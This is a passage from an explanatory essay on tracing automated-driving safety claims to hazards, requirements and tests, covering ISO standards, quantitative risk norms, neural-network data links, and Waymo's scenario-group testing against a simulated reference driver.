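| Requirement to design | The planning software limits the speed to 48 km/h, assuming a 0.5-second reaction and braking at 7 m/s² | Which component is responsible and what it assumes |
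| Design to test | From 45 km/h, the car stops in time on a dry road but not on a wet one | Whether the tests exercise the requirement, and where a failure leads |

On the wet road, the car brakes at only 5 m/s², so it needs about 22 m to stop and reaches the pedestrian's path at roughly 16 km/h. The engineers need the links to trace the collision with the dummy back to the assumed 7 m/s² and then look for other parts of the design that rely on the same number. They can do this only if somebody wrote the assumption down. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) applied a method for recording such assumptions to two scenarios under German traffic law, and found that it helped to identify and treat gaps in the specification.

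A very similar event happened in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo robotaxi struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school during drop-off time. The company said the child had minor injuries, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation. With a complete traceability chain, an investigator could check whether the developer had analysed children hidden by double-parked vehicles, what speed the requirements allowed there, and whether the car kept to it. If the car kept to the allowed speed, the requirement may be inadequate.

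### What the standards ask for

Nolte and Maurer compare three standards, which differ a good deal in how much traceability they demand:

| Standard | Subject | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Failures of vehicle electronics | Engineers must be able to trace hardware and software safety requirements to the hardware and software architecture |
| ISO 21448 | Inadequate design or performance without a failure | Traceability is "desirable", with no specific requirements |
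| ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 | Systems engineering in general | Every process must produce traceability documentation |

A gap in the specification, such as the missing occluded areas, falls under ISO 21448, which has the weakest traceability requirements of the three. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 requires more, but it is not a vehicle safety standard, and the automotive standards generally do not refer to its details.

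The automotive standards also cover the start of the chain in little detail. ISO 26262 concentrates on requirements that come from laws and other standards. ISO 21448 does not explicitly mention the needs of affected people, even though it requires acceptance criteria, which Nolte and Maurer think nobody can define properly without analysing those needs. They attribute this gap to the industry's history, because car makers used to have to satisfy mainly their customers, whom they understood well, whereas a driverless car affects everybody on the street.

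A safety case also needs links to the standards themselves. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) points out that the industry has not agreed on which standards developers of automated vehicles should follow. It calls for developers to justify their selection and to link each standard's requirements to their decisions about the development process.

### Where the links break

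Some safety measures, such as "fewer injuries than human drivers", apply to the whole domain and do not translate into a limit for a single test. Nolte and colleagues describe splitting such measures into pass and fail criteria as an unsolved problem, whether or not the system uses AI. Loba and colleagues separate "global" acceptance criteria from "scenario-based" ones in their safety argument and leave the connection between them for future work. Splitting a domain-wide measure is difficult partly because many combinations of limits for the separate classes would give the same total.

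Developers can get part of the way. Betschinske and colleagues discuss a method in an annex to ISO 21448 that converts an acceptable rate of harm into an acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour. In the parked-vehicle example, the developer might accept one injury per million hours from passing vans too fast. If a pedestrian steps out on one such occasion in 1,000, and half of those encounters cause an injury, then the car may pass a van too fast at most

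$$\frac{10^{-6}}{0.001 \times 0.5} = 0.002$$

times per hour, or once every 500 hours. Engineers can observe this behaviour far more often than injuries, so the new limit is much easier to check. But it is still a rate. If the car passes one van too fast this afternoon, that neither meets nor breaks a limit of once every 500 hours, and the engineers still need a separate rule for judging the event.

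Favaro and colleagues point out that a rate based on extrapolation cannot be traced back to the events it is meant to count. An assessor can examine each of Waymo's 20 observed contacts. A developer that instead recorded 200 near misses and assumed that one in 1,000 would have injured somebody would estimate 0.2 injuries. The assessor could inspect the near misses and question the assumption, but there would be no injury to investigate.

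Tracing the inputs of such a figure is still worthwhile. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) estimates, for illustration, how often a fleet would kill pedestrians at crosswalks. It assumes that each of 1,000 vans drives 22 hours a day and has three near misses a year, and that one near miss in 3,000 is fatal. That gives one death in about 8 million driving hours, or $1.25 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour. The paper's rate for human drivers in Berlin is $4.64 \times 10^{-10}$ per hour, about 270 times lower, so the vans fail the comparison.

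Because they write out each step, a reader can find an error. They give Berlin's annual mileage as 8.623 million km, which would take about 359,000 hours at their average speed of 24 km/h, but they continue with 359 million hours. The hours are probably right and the mileage should be 8,623 million km, since German uses a dot to separate thousands. If they had used the wrong mileage, the human death rate would have come out 1,000 times higher and the vans would have passed.

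#### Learned components

Neural networks break the link between requirement and design. The aviation software standard DO-178C requires engineers to refine each requirement until a programmer could write the code from it without further information. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that this is generally impossible for the tasks people give to neural networks, such as recognising pedestrians in images. Engineers use a network because they could not divide the task into smaller steps. Training produces a large set of numbers, and nobody can identify which ones enable the network to recognise a person behind a van. Engineers also cannot expect the network to pass every test, so a single failure no longer shows that it has violated its requirement.

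Aravantinos and Diehl propose other links instead. Engineers can divide the domain into parts, such as roundabouts and one-way streets, and link every training image to a part. If too many images belong to one part, the division is too coarse to justify any of them. Engineers can also link each version of the network to the previous version and to the measured improvement that justified the change. Aravantinos and Diehl admit that a developer could get round this by hiding the intermediate versions.

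They also print the reviews from the safety conference that rejected their paper. One reviewer raised the serious objection that linking requirements to training data gives no confidence that the trained network will fulfil them. In the case study by Nolte and colleagues, the gap in the specification leads to a requirement that the training data contain labelled occluded areas. A developer could fully meet this requirement and still have a network that reacts too late when a child runs out.

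More recent work makes the links to data more precise but does not remove this problem. *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (Rabe, 2026) proposes defining the ODD as a set of scenarios and linking each scenario to the recordings that contain it. The developer can then see which scenarios have too few recordings, but still cannot see what the network learned from those recordings.

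### Complete links and a missing pedestrian

Even an unbroken traceability chain shows only that its parts are consistent. Nolte and Maurer say that models help with consistency but cannot ensure completeness. A hazard that nobody thought of has no requirement and no test, so an assessor has no broken link to notice.

In their crosswalk example, Salem and colleagues derive the car's rules from the German traffic code. A crosswalk is valid if it has the right markings and sign, a pedestrian near it is assumed to intend to cross, and the car must then stop. Each rule has a legal basis, and the list of hazards includes a collision at a crossing. But if the pedestrian crosses between the car and the crosswalk, too far from the crosswalk to count as "near", no rule requires the car to stop, and it continues at its target speed. Salem and colleagues found this problem by changing the scenario,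 and checking the links would not have revealed it.

A requirement can also have a good reason behind it and still be wrong. The Cruise robotaxi dragged the pedestrian during a manoeuvre that was supposed to improve safety. A developer could link such a manoeuvre to a real hazard, a car standing in traffic after a crash, and test it hundreds of times without considering that somebody might be under the car.

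Salem and colleagues add a requirement that the car "reliably" detect whether pedestrians at crosswalks intend to cross. Engineers could link many test results to that requirement, but they cannot tell whether the car meets it until somebody defines "reliably".

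## Why more general claims are harder to trace

A requirement to detect pedestrians' intentions "reliably" applies at every crosswalk and in any weather, partly because it contains no number that engineers could test. They could easily link a narrower requirement to a test, such as detecting 99 out of 100 adults who walk towards one particular crosswalk in daylight, but it would cover very little. This suggests a general conflict between how much a claim covers and how well people can trace it:

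1. A claim covers more situations by leaving out details of context, such as the street, the weather or the speed.
2. People need those details to link the claim to particular events, hazards, requirements and tests.
3. For a given amount of effort, wider claims therefore have weaker links.

Premise 1 describes the usual way to widen a claim, but a developer can also list more scenarios. "The car stops in time in these 10,000 scenarios" covers more than the same claim about ten scenarios, without leaving anything out. The developer then has to maintain 10,000 sets of links, so the conclusion needs the words "for a given amount of effort".

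Premise 2 is clearly true of hazard-to-test links, because nobody can run a test of the hidden pedestrian without choosing a speed and a distance. It is less true of tracing a failure to its cause. Investigators used recordings to work out what went wrong in the Cruise robotaxi, and the wording of the company's safety claims didn't affect their ability to do so. Premise 2 also requires only that somebody has recorded the details somewhere. An injury rate for a whole city doesn't show the streets where injuries happened, but anyone with the underlying list of injuries can look them up.

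### How the links weaken

The simplest reason is abstraction. An engineer can trace the requirement "Beside vehicles that can hide a person, the car must be able to stop within 20 m" to a particular hazard and a particular speed limit in the software. "The car must avoid collisions with pedestrians" also covers crosswalks, driveways and people getting out of taxis. If the car fails a test, it has clearly broken this requirement, but the engineer can't tell from the requirement what to change.

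*An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* requires a specification to keep only the scenario details that influence the required behaviour. For example, it would include the height of a parked van, because a person can hide behind a tall one, but not the van's colour. Engineers investigating a failure may still need the colour, because the car's perception can depend on it.

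Statistical extrapolation weakens the links differently. Suppose a fleet passes parked vans a million times in a year. Engineers review 10,000 of these passes at random, find three that were too fast, and estimate about 300 for the whole year. They can open the recordings of those three, but they don't know where or when the other 297 or so happened. If the company kept every recording, the engineers could still find the others, but they would have to review the remaining 990,000 passes.

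A forecast is harder to trace. If the developer predicts injuries from the 300 fast passes, there are no recordings of those injuries to review. Favaro and colleagues describe this problem with extrapolated rates.

The third mechanism is growth in the number of links. Putze and colleagues note that the number of scenario classes must be manageable as well as finite. With 67 classes and 200 requirements, engineers must consider 13,400 pairs to decide which requirements apply to which classes. Doubling both numbers quadruples the pairs. If each class also has 1,000 tests, there are 67,000 results to link. If one link in 1,000 is wrong, the safety case contains about 67 wrong links, and an assessor who checks 100 links at random has only about a 10% chance of finding one. Nobody has time to check every detail, even though the developer has recorded them all.

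### Two speed rules for one street

A developer might consider two requirements for the scenario with the pedestrian hidden between parked vehicles. One is a street rule, "drive at no more than 30 km/h past parked cars on this street type", and the other is a stopping rule, "always be able to stop within the visible distance".

The street rule traces to one scenario. A car that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 8.5 m to stop from 30 km/h. An assessor can trace the 30 km/h figure back to a hazard analysis that assumed nobody would step out within that distance, and forward to a test on such a street. But the rule does not apply to a crate beyond a bend or a fallen cyclist behind a bus.

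The stopping rule covers those obstructions too, even if nobody foresaw them. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, derive the speed it allows. With a reaction time $t$, a braking rate $a$ and an available distance $d$, the stopping calculation used earlier for the 20 m tests gives a highest speed of

$$v = \sqrt{t^2a^2 + 2ad} - ta$$

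With 12 m of view, a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², this gives 10.4 m/s, or about 37 km/h. With only 5 m of view, it gives about 21 km/h. The street rule is therefore stricter than necessary in the first case and too permissive in the second.

The 37 km/h comes from a calculation using distance, reaction time and braking, and no single hazard analysis justifies it. The distance depends on the sensors and the surroundings, the reaction time on the software, and the braking on the tyres and the road. Graubohm and colleagues use more cautious example values, with a reaction time of 1 second and braking of 6.5 m/s². With these, the same 12 m of view allows only about 27 km/h, although the wording of the requirement hasn't changed.

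Even "visible distance" needs interpretation. On a straight street, the car can see far along its own lane past the parked van, so under a literal reading it could drive at 50 km/h while a child stands behind the van. To account for the child, the developer has to measure the distance to the nearest place where somebody could step into the car's path. Graubohm and colleagues do this and apply the limit only while a pedestrian could still get in front of the car before it passes.

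The permitted speed falls as the car approaches that place. Graubohm and colleagues simulated a car passing 0.325 m from three large recreational vehicles on a narrow street with a 30 km/h limit. They assumed that pedestrians walk at 1.6 m/s. The car averaged about 10 km/h beside the vehicles and took 29.1 seconds for the whole stretch instead of 16.8. With extremely pessimistic assumptions, it took 76 seconds.

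The slower car could still hit somebody who ran out faster than assumed or jumped out of one of the parked vehicles. Graubohm and colleagues point out that quantifying this residual risk would require exposure data for the ODD. They also call their explicit rule traceable. That is fair for the links from the rule to the software and its assumptions, which may be clearer than those of the street rule, but the links from the rule to particular hazards and to the remaining risk are weak.

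Regulators already accept different evidence for specific and general requirements. Op den Camp and de Gelder explain that UN Regulation No. 157 contains both kinds. For a specific requirement, such as the minimum following distance, the developer can provide a complete matrix of the tests it ran. For a general requirement without a strict metric, the manufacturer has to show how the system responds in relevant scenarios and use quantified evidence to argue that the response is good enough.

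Nolte and Maurer conclude that developers must balance context-specific and context-agnostic requirements, because nobody can capture every relevant scenario of the open world at design time. They do not specify what the right balance is. In the parked-vehicle example, the developer could adopt both rules and have the car obey the lower speed. It would drive at 30 km/h with 12 m of view and at 21 km/h with 5 m. The stopping rule would cover obstructions that nobody listed, and the street rule would limit the speed if the car overestimated how far it could see.

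### The quantitative risk norm

Some developers start with the general claim instead of building up to it from scenarios. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) proposes replacing the hazard analysis of ISO 26262, in which engineers list hazards, combine them with driving situations and rate each combination. The paper argues that an ADS can meet a practically infinite number of situations, and that its own decisions affect which ones it meets.

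Those decisions also affect what counts as a hazard. A fault that limits braking to 4 m/s² is dangerous for a human driver who expects the car to brake harder. An ADS that detects the fault can slow down and keep a longer gap, so the same fault may be harmless.

The method has five steps:

1. Sort consequences into classes by severity, and set the highest acceptable frequency for each. The example has three injury classes and three "quality" classes, which cover things such as dented bodywork.
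2. Sort all possible incidents into types, such as a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist at less than 10 km/h.
3. Estimate what share of each incident type ends in each class of consequence.
4. Give each type a frequency limit, so that the expected total in every class stays below its own limit.
5. Turn each limit into a safety goal, for example to keep collisions with pedestrians and cyclists at less than 10 km/h below a certain frequency.

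Write $f_k$ for the frequency limit of incident type $k$, $s_{jk}$ for the share of those incidents that end in consequence $j$, and $F_j$ for the acceptable frequency of that consequence. The limits have to satisfy

$$\sum_k s_{jk} f_k < F_j$$

for every class of consequence. In an illustration by Warg and colleagues, 70% of the slow collisions cause light injuries and 30% moderate ones. Suppose the developer allows four such collisions per million hours, which would cause 1.2 moderate injuries. If faster collisions cause another 0.5 and the norm allows only 1.5 in total, the plan fails. The developer then has to reduce slow collisions to below about 3.3 per million hours or make the faster ones rarer.

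Werling and colleagues also use risk budgets, but they usually write each top-level requirement for a single scenario, as in "The System shall avoid a collision in scenario X". Each requirement stays linked to a scenario, but the developer still has to consider whether the list is missing any scenarios.

Warg and colleagues avoid that problem by making the list of incident types complete by definition, which is an advantage over a list of hazards. If the types do not overlap and together include every conceivable incident, an unforeseen event must belong to one of them. For example, a collision with a pedestrian carrying a mattress would count against a limit even if no scenario catalogue included such a pedestrian.

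The list of incident types covers all outcomes, but not necessarily all their causes. A list with only two types, "somebody gets hurt" and "nobody gets hurt", would also be complete, but it wouldn't help engineers design a car. The estimated injuries can also be wrong even if the list is complete. The example types classify collisions by impact speed, but a person dragged under a car can suffer much worse injuries than the impact speed would suggest. Warg and colleagues also acknowledge that incidents the car causes between other road users may be harder to define, and they only surmise that engineers can treat a three-party collision as a sum of two-party incidents.

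The resulting safety goals do not specify a driving situation, a type of failure, a minimum braking performance or the time within which the car must react to a fault. ISO 26262 would normally give engineers such details, which are easy to connect to a component. Under the risk norm, engineers have to work them out later, when they design a system that can meet the limits. *ESPLANADE* (Warg, 2020), the final report of the project behind the norm, defends this order by arguing that the relevant situations depend largely on the implementation. This order also lets a manufacturer use one norm for many variants of a vehicle.

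So engineers still need the link from a hidden pedestrian to a speed limit, but it is now part of the design rather than the safety goals. They depend on it heavily before launch, because showing directly that an incident happens less than once per million hours takes about three million hours without one, by the calculation Kalra and Paddock used for miles. Until the fleet has driven that long, the developer has to argue from the design and its tests.

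Broad incident types can also hide who gets hurt. If it is harder to design a car to avoid children than adults, the car could meet its limit on deaths even though all the victims were children, which Warg and colleagues consider hardly acceptable. A developer could prevent this by setting a separate limit for collisions with children, but directly confirming a limit of one such collision per ten million hours takes 30 million hours. Narrower types are also useful only if the car can tell them apart. Warg and colleagues give the example of pedestrians with haemophilia, whom no camera could identify.

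Later work considers the driving situation again, while the car is on the road. *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, by Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, describes a car that estimates the risk of the current scene and adjusts its speed and planned braking. In the case study, a pedestrian may enter the road while another vehicle follows the car. Without the vehicle behind, the car may brake harder, so it can drive faster and still meet the risk norm. The calculation depends on models of hidden risks and of how road users behave, and engineers would need to trace those models too.

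### Whether the conflict is necessary

In principle, a general claim can remain traceable, because the details can be stored outside it. For example, developers can record how much each event contributes to a total. In the earlier importance-sampling calculation, 250 of 1,000 simulated encounters with hidden pedestrians caused an injury, and each injury had a weight of 0.04. Each one adds 0.004 percentage points to the estimated harm probability of 1%. If the developer saves every run with its weight, an assessor can trace the 1% back to the 250 runs that caused an injury and inspect any of them.

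The developer also has to keep the parameter values, the versions of the driving software and the simulator, and the data behind the weights, or the assessor cannot reproduce the result. These records only help with events that happened, at least in simulation. For instance, the upper limit of 1% after 300 passes traces back only to successful runs. An assessor can check that those tests were suitable, but cannot examine the injuries that the limit still allows. Keeping more records therefore cannot fully resolve the conflict for predictions of rare harm.

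#### General rules with formal proofs

A formal proof can cover a whole range of situations without a list of scenarios. Computers check each logical step, and the result holds for every combination of values that the model allows. Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, apply this idea to the rule "There are no impacts with pedestrians". Their proof would rest on four assumptions:

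- The planning software requests maximum braking whenever continuing would be unsafe.
- The sensors locate any pedestrian within range to within a stated error.
- The brakes deliver the requested deceleration to within a stated tolerance.
- Pedestrians move no faster than a stated limit.

If the rule follows from these assumptions, a collision can happen only when at least one of them is false. Investigators would have a short list to check after any collision, even one in a scenario nobody had imagined. A very general rule would therefore be easier to trace than many specific ones when investigating collisions.

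Krook and colleagues connect the proof to a quantitative risk norm. In their illustrative example, the car meets a pedestrian once per 1,000 hours on urban roads at 50 km/h, and the norm allows one impact below 10 km/h per 100,000 hours. At most one encounter in 100 may therefore end in such an impact. They divide this 1% among the sensors, the planning software and the brakes. Adding the three failure probabilities gives an upper limit on the combined probability of failure even if the failures aren't independent, whereas the BMW example with three sensors requires independence.

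The same norm allows an impact above 40 km/h only once per billion hours, or in one encounter in a million. A sensor failure could cause a fast impact as well as a slow one, so the developer would have to make such failures much rarer than 1% or show separately that they hardly ever cause fast impacts.

Krook and colleagues illustrate the structure of the argument with simple models and assume that a proof exists. They offer no evidence for the assumption about pedestrians and say a developer would have to validate it for the roads in question. The assumption about sensors would also have to change for the parked-vehicle scenario, since a child behind a van can be within range but hidden. Some designs may be impossible or very hard to model formally, and discovering this could force an expensive redesign. Krook and colleagues say case studies of complex systems are still needed.

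#### Dividing the domain into cells

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) uses statistics instead of a proof to keep the details of context. The method divides the ODD into cells, each a combination of conditions such as fog at dawn. For each machine-learning component, the developer writes a contract that links assumptions about the conditions to a probability of correct behaviour in each cell. The overall figure is the average over the cells, weighted by how often each occurs, much like the risk formula for the domain.

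They tested the method on software that detects people in images recorded from cars:

| Conditions | People detected | People missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The estimates use the same formula as those of Werling and colleagues, which amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so the figure for fog is $6/24$. The 22 people in fog make up 0.09% of the total. Even if the software had detected 65% of them, the overall rate would have risen by less than 0.04 percentage points. An assessor who saw only the overall rate of 65.3% would have no reason to suspect a problem in fog, but could see it immediately in the separate cells.

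Weighting the cells produces the same overall rate of 65.3%, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty by the method's own measure. The extra uncertainty reflects how little data some cells contain and doubt about how often each set of conditions occurs. In one extreme case, the data contained a single truck on a foggy night, and the software missed it. The estimated detection rate for those conditions is 33%, which comes mostly from the imaginary observations.

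The method's main drawback is that some cells contain little data. Ten conditions with three values each would produce 59,049 cells, more than twice the number of people in the whole test. The problem of too many links therefore reappears as a shortage of data per cell. Herd and colleagues expect a realistic ODD to have dozens of such conditions and suggest arranging the cells in a hierarchy.

The links also depend on correct labels. When Herd and colleagues deliberately moved results from clear days into the foggy cell, the estimate for that cell became too optimistic. If the car can't identify the conditions with certainty, the method can split one observation between cells, for example counting a missed person as 0.8 of a failure in one cell and 0.2 in another. An assessor can still follow that link, but the observation is no longer tied to a single set of conditions.

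Like other scenario-based methods, CUBICS provides no information about conditions outside its cells. It also treats all failures within a cell as equally serious, so missing a distant person counts as much as missing one directly ahead. The tests covered one component at a time, and Herd and colleagues leave combining contracts across components to future work. An engineer could therefore use the contracts to trace a poor detection rate to fog at dawn, but not yet to trace a car's injury rate to the same cause.

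Developers can merge sparse cells to get more data for each estimate, but merging fog with rain would hide which of them causes the failures. Judging related scenarios as a group involves a similar compromise.

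## Judging groups of scenarios instead of single events or totals

Suppose the developer in the three-class risk example releases a software update that halves the probability of harm when a vehicle brakes hard or cuts in, but raises it from 1% to 1.3% when a hidden pedestrian steps out. The car encounters each class of scenario as often as before.

| Scenario class | Harm per 1,000 hours before | Harm per 1,000 hours after | Change |
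|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes hard | 0.0005 | 0.00025 | −50% |
| Another vehicle cuts in | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | −50% |
| Hidden pedestrian steps out | 0.001 | 0.0013 | +30% |
| All listed classes | 0.0019 | 0.00175 | −8% |

Over ten million hours of driving, the update would reduce the number of people the fleet injures from 19 to about 17.5, but increase the number of hidden pedestrians among them from 10 to 13. A developer who looked only at the total would approve the update.

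Judging every scenario separately would not work well either, because almost any update makes the car slightly worse in a few of its thousands of test scenarios. A rule against any worsening would block nearly every update. The compromise is to sort related scenarios into groups and set a minimum score for each group. If hidden pedestrians form their own group with a limit of 1%, the update fails.

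### How Waymo finds and groups scenarios

Waymo's collision avoidance testing covers conflicts in which another road user does something surprising and the car must brake or swerve urgently. It leaves out conflicts that the car starts and failures such as a broken sensor, which Waymo examines in other ways.

Kusano and colleagues describe how engineers first combine types of road user, starting and ending positions, manoeuvres, traffic signs and road features. The engineers drop combinations that lie outside the ODD or cannot produce a conflict, such as two oncoming vehicles that both turn right. They also consider factors that could make a conflict harder for the car to handle, such as a blocked view, a steep hill or low sun. Then they compare the list with national crash databases and recordings of human crashes and near-crashes.

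When Waymo prepared to operate in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, its engineers started from the scenarios they had used for suburban Chandler, Arizona. Their driving data showed eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas, and map data showed 34% more street parking. The old set included pedestrians who emerge from behind parked vehicles, but had fewer scenarios with double-parked vehicles. The engineers added more of these scenarios, including one in which a person jumps from the back of a delivery truck.

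As a check, they reviewed 419 simulated collisions from road tests in which a specialist had taken over from the car. The scenario set did not cover 106 of them (25%), including 46 that involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in new ways. The engineers added scenarios to fill these gaps. Kusano and colleagues emphasise that the set already covered most of the events, but 25% is a high share to miss. The review could also find only gaps that the test cars had happened to encounter.

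The final set contained over 13,000 scenarios in 35 "safety groups", which Waymo defines by the type of conflict and the other road user. One group, for example, covers vehicles that cut across the car's path from the side, whether turning left, turning right or going straight. Each scenario also belongs to one of two larger groups, for vehicles or for pedestrians and cyclists.

### Scoring against an attentive driver

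Engineers simulate each scenario with the automated car and with NIEON, Waymo's reference driver. They record whether each collides and whether the predicted probability of a serious injury is high enough for the collision to count as a serious injury event. The threshold is 5% for collisions between vehicles and 10% for most pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. It is 1.5% for child pedestrians because the injury model does not account for age.

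Under the 2022 rule, the car passes if, in every group, including the two large ones, it has no more collisions and no more serious injury events than the reference driver. The collision count leaves out impacts to the rear of the car and impacts while it is stationary. The testing also does not estimate whether an emergency stop would cause a third vehicle to crash. A fleet that braked too readily and caused many rear-end collisions could therefore still pass.

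The reference driver's response time depends on how quickly the danger becomes clear. An analyst marks when the surprising behaviour begins and when it has become unmistakable. If $r$ is the time between those two moments, the response time is

$$t = a + b\,r$$

where Waymo fits $a$ and $b$ to data on human drivers. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, report that the driver's braking then builds up to 8.3 m/s² in a little over a quarter of a second.

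Waymo can make the test stricter by reducing $a$, which works much like choosing a quicker human driver. It uses a smaller $a$ for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles. A small change in the reference driver's response time can reverse the result. In the earlier set of 1,000 parked-vehicle tests with evenly spread speeds, the car hit the pedestrian in about 35. A reference driver who responds after 0.8 seconds and brakes at 8.3 m/s² would hit the pedestrian in about 137, ignoring the time the braking takes to build up, so the car passes easily. A driver who responds after 0.6 seconds would never hit the pedestrian, so the car fails.

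Waymo's engineers check that a group's scenarios are of the right difficulty by running quicker and slower versions of the reference driver and testing whether their collision rates differ significantly. If the rates don't, the engineers add scenarios to the group. For example, if the usual version collides in 10% of scenarios and a slower one in 15%, a group needs roughly 140 scenarios to show the difference at the 5% significance level.

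#### The reference driver inherits the car's speed

NIEON takes over only when the conflict begins, at whatever speed the automated car was driving. The comparison therefore measures how well the car reacts but not whether it should have slowed down earlier.

Scanlon and colleagues tested both drivers on reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler. In 36 avoidable crashes where the car had to respond to somebody else, the simulated Waymo car avoided 20 without any emergency manoeuvre, for example by slowing down early. Those 20 did not involve the reference driver. Of the other 16, the Waymo car avoided 12 and the reference driver avoided 10.

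In one of its six collisions, the reference driver had a slightly higher injury risk than the human in the original fatal crash. The human had been driving just below the speed limit, while the reference driver used the Waymo car's speed, which was exactly at the limit.

The same issue affects the Santa Monica collision with the child behind the double-parked SUV. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, while Waymo's model of a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If that model is NIEON, as seems likely, the simulated human also started at 17 mph. A driver who had slowed to 12 mph beside the double-parked cars could not have hit the child at 14 mph. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was appropriately cautious near the school, which a comparison of reactions cannot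 determine.

Changes in the car's behaviour also change the benchmark. Kusano and colleagues report that a new software version had more simulated collisions in one group of pedestrian scenarios, because it braked early where the old version had passed close by. Compared with the reference driver, the group was only one collision worse, because the new behaviour also affected when that driver began to react. The group still passed, and Waymo made no changes because it considered the new behaviour more cautious. That may well have been right, but if an update made the car approach parked vans faster, the car and the reference driver would both hit more pedestrians, and the group could pass even though the streets had become more dangerous.

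### Why passing every group gives no crash rate

In the results published in 2022, the car met the criterion for both collisions and serious injuries. Kusano and colleagues do not give the scores of individual groups, so readers cannot tell how close any group came to failing. When Waymo repeated the evaluation about ten times with the same software, group scores usually changed by no more than 1.5% of the number of scenarios in the group. An average group has about 370 scenarios, so a margin of five or six collisions could come from variation between runs.

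Waymo does not weight the scenarios by how often they occur on the road, because it aims to check that the car can handle every relevant kind of conflict. A 5% collision rate in a group therefore cannot be converted into collisions per million miles.

Because group scores leave out the weights, errors in estimated exposure don't affect them, though they can distort a total. In the original three-class example, underestimating exposure to hidden pedestrians by a factor of ten made the true total nearly six times the estimate.

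The disadvantage is that a common scenario counts no more than a rare one. If the car did at least as well as the reference driver in every scenario, its total risk in those scenarios would be at least as low, however often each one occurred. Doing better on average within a group does not guarantee this. Suppose a group contains 100 scenarios in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and 100 in which somebody jumps from a truck. Compared with the reference driver, the car has five more collisions in the van scenarios and ten fewer in the truck scenarios. It passes because it has five fewer collisions overall. But if the van scenarios are 20 times as common on the road, the car will hit more people than the reference driver would.

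### The twelve approval criteria

Collision avoidance testing is the fourth of twelve criteria that Favarò and colleagues published in 2025 for approving a new version of the system. The others include cybersecurity, requirements verification, improper stops that obstruct traffic, and monitoring after launch. Some of the criteria measure how thoroughly the company has done its work rather than how well the car drives.

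Four of the criteria clearly mix totals or group scores with the study of particular events:

| Criterion | Totals and scores | Particular events and situations |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with an adjusted human rate | How the car behaves in specific types of interaction |
| Rules of the road | Minimum scores for groups of scenarios, and targets such as violations per mile | A review of selected events |
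| Vulnerable road users | A summary of the car's performance around pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Notable events from all the criteria, and clusters of similar ones |
| High-severity assessment | Coverage of foreseeable scenarios that could cause severe injuries, and how often new ones turn up | Collision outcomes, and whether the car contributed to them |

The criterion for vulnerable road users is the most likely to reveal the problem with the update described at the start of this section, because it collects pedestrian results from all the other criteria. However, it is a qualitative analysis whose targets depend on context, so Waymo's reviewers would still have to decide whether a 30% increase was too much.

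Favarò and colleagues say that a full numerical sum of the risks from so many different sources is "not currently achievable". The criteria produce different kinds of results. A collision rate is measured in collisions per mile, a group score does not include exposure, and a hazard analysis may yield only the percentage of work completed. For cybersecurity, Waymo may not know how likely an attempted attack is. Adding the results would also count some events more than once, since a severe collision with a pedestrian could affect at least three of the four criteria in the table.

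People therefore have to weigh the results. The person responsible for each method writes a report, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. No criterion formally takes priority over the others, and a single failing indicator is seldom enough to conclude that the risk is unreasonable. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* defends combining metrics and methods on the grounds that none of them can evaluate the car's safety alone.

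The board can also approve a version with restrictions. It can exclude conditions such as dense fog, introduce the software gradually, or limit how far the fleet drives in each city. Limiting driving lowers the expected number of injuries by reducing exposure. If the updated car in the example drove one million hours instead of ten million, expected injuries would fall from 17.5 to about 1.75, but each hidden pedestrian it met would still have a 1.3% chance of injury.

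### A group test and a crash rate from outside the company

Researchers led from the University of Michigan have proposed a two-part test that an outside organisation could run without access to the car's software (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*). The Behavioral Competency Test checks separate driving skills, somewhat like a human driving test. The Driving Intelligence Test estimates a crash rate in simulated traffic.

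The competency test has a stricter rule than Waymo's. Each skill has its own set of cases, and a single collision in any of them means the car fails that skill. The researchers leave out trivially easy cases and those that would require harder braking than they observed in human drivers.

Passing every case is supposed to show, at a stated level of confidence, that the car has the skill. This assumes that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, where riskier cases must be more alike to count as similar. In the worked example of a vehicle cutting in, Liu and colleagues set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. The earlier example of the pedestrian against a dark doorway violates that assumption.

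The crash-rate test applies importance sampling to whole streams of traffic. At critical moments, the simulator makes one nearby vehicle more likely to do something dangerous. Because it simulates continuous traffic, it can also produce conflicts that nobody wrote into a scenario.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied both tests to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. It passed 6 of the 14 skills. The table shows five of them, with three runs of each case:

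| Skill | Cases | Runs that ended in a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to a vehicle cutting in | 36 | 0% | Pass |
| Turn left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 2.6% | Fail |
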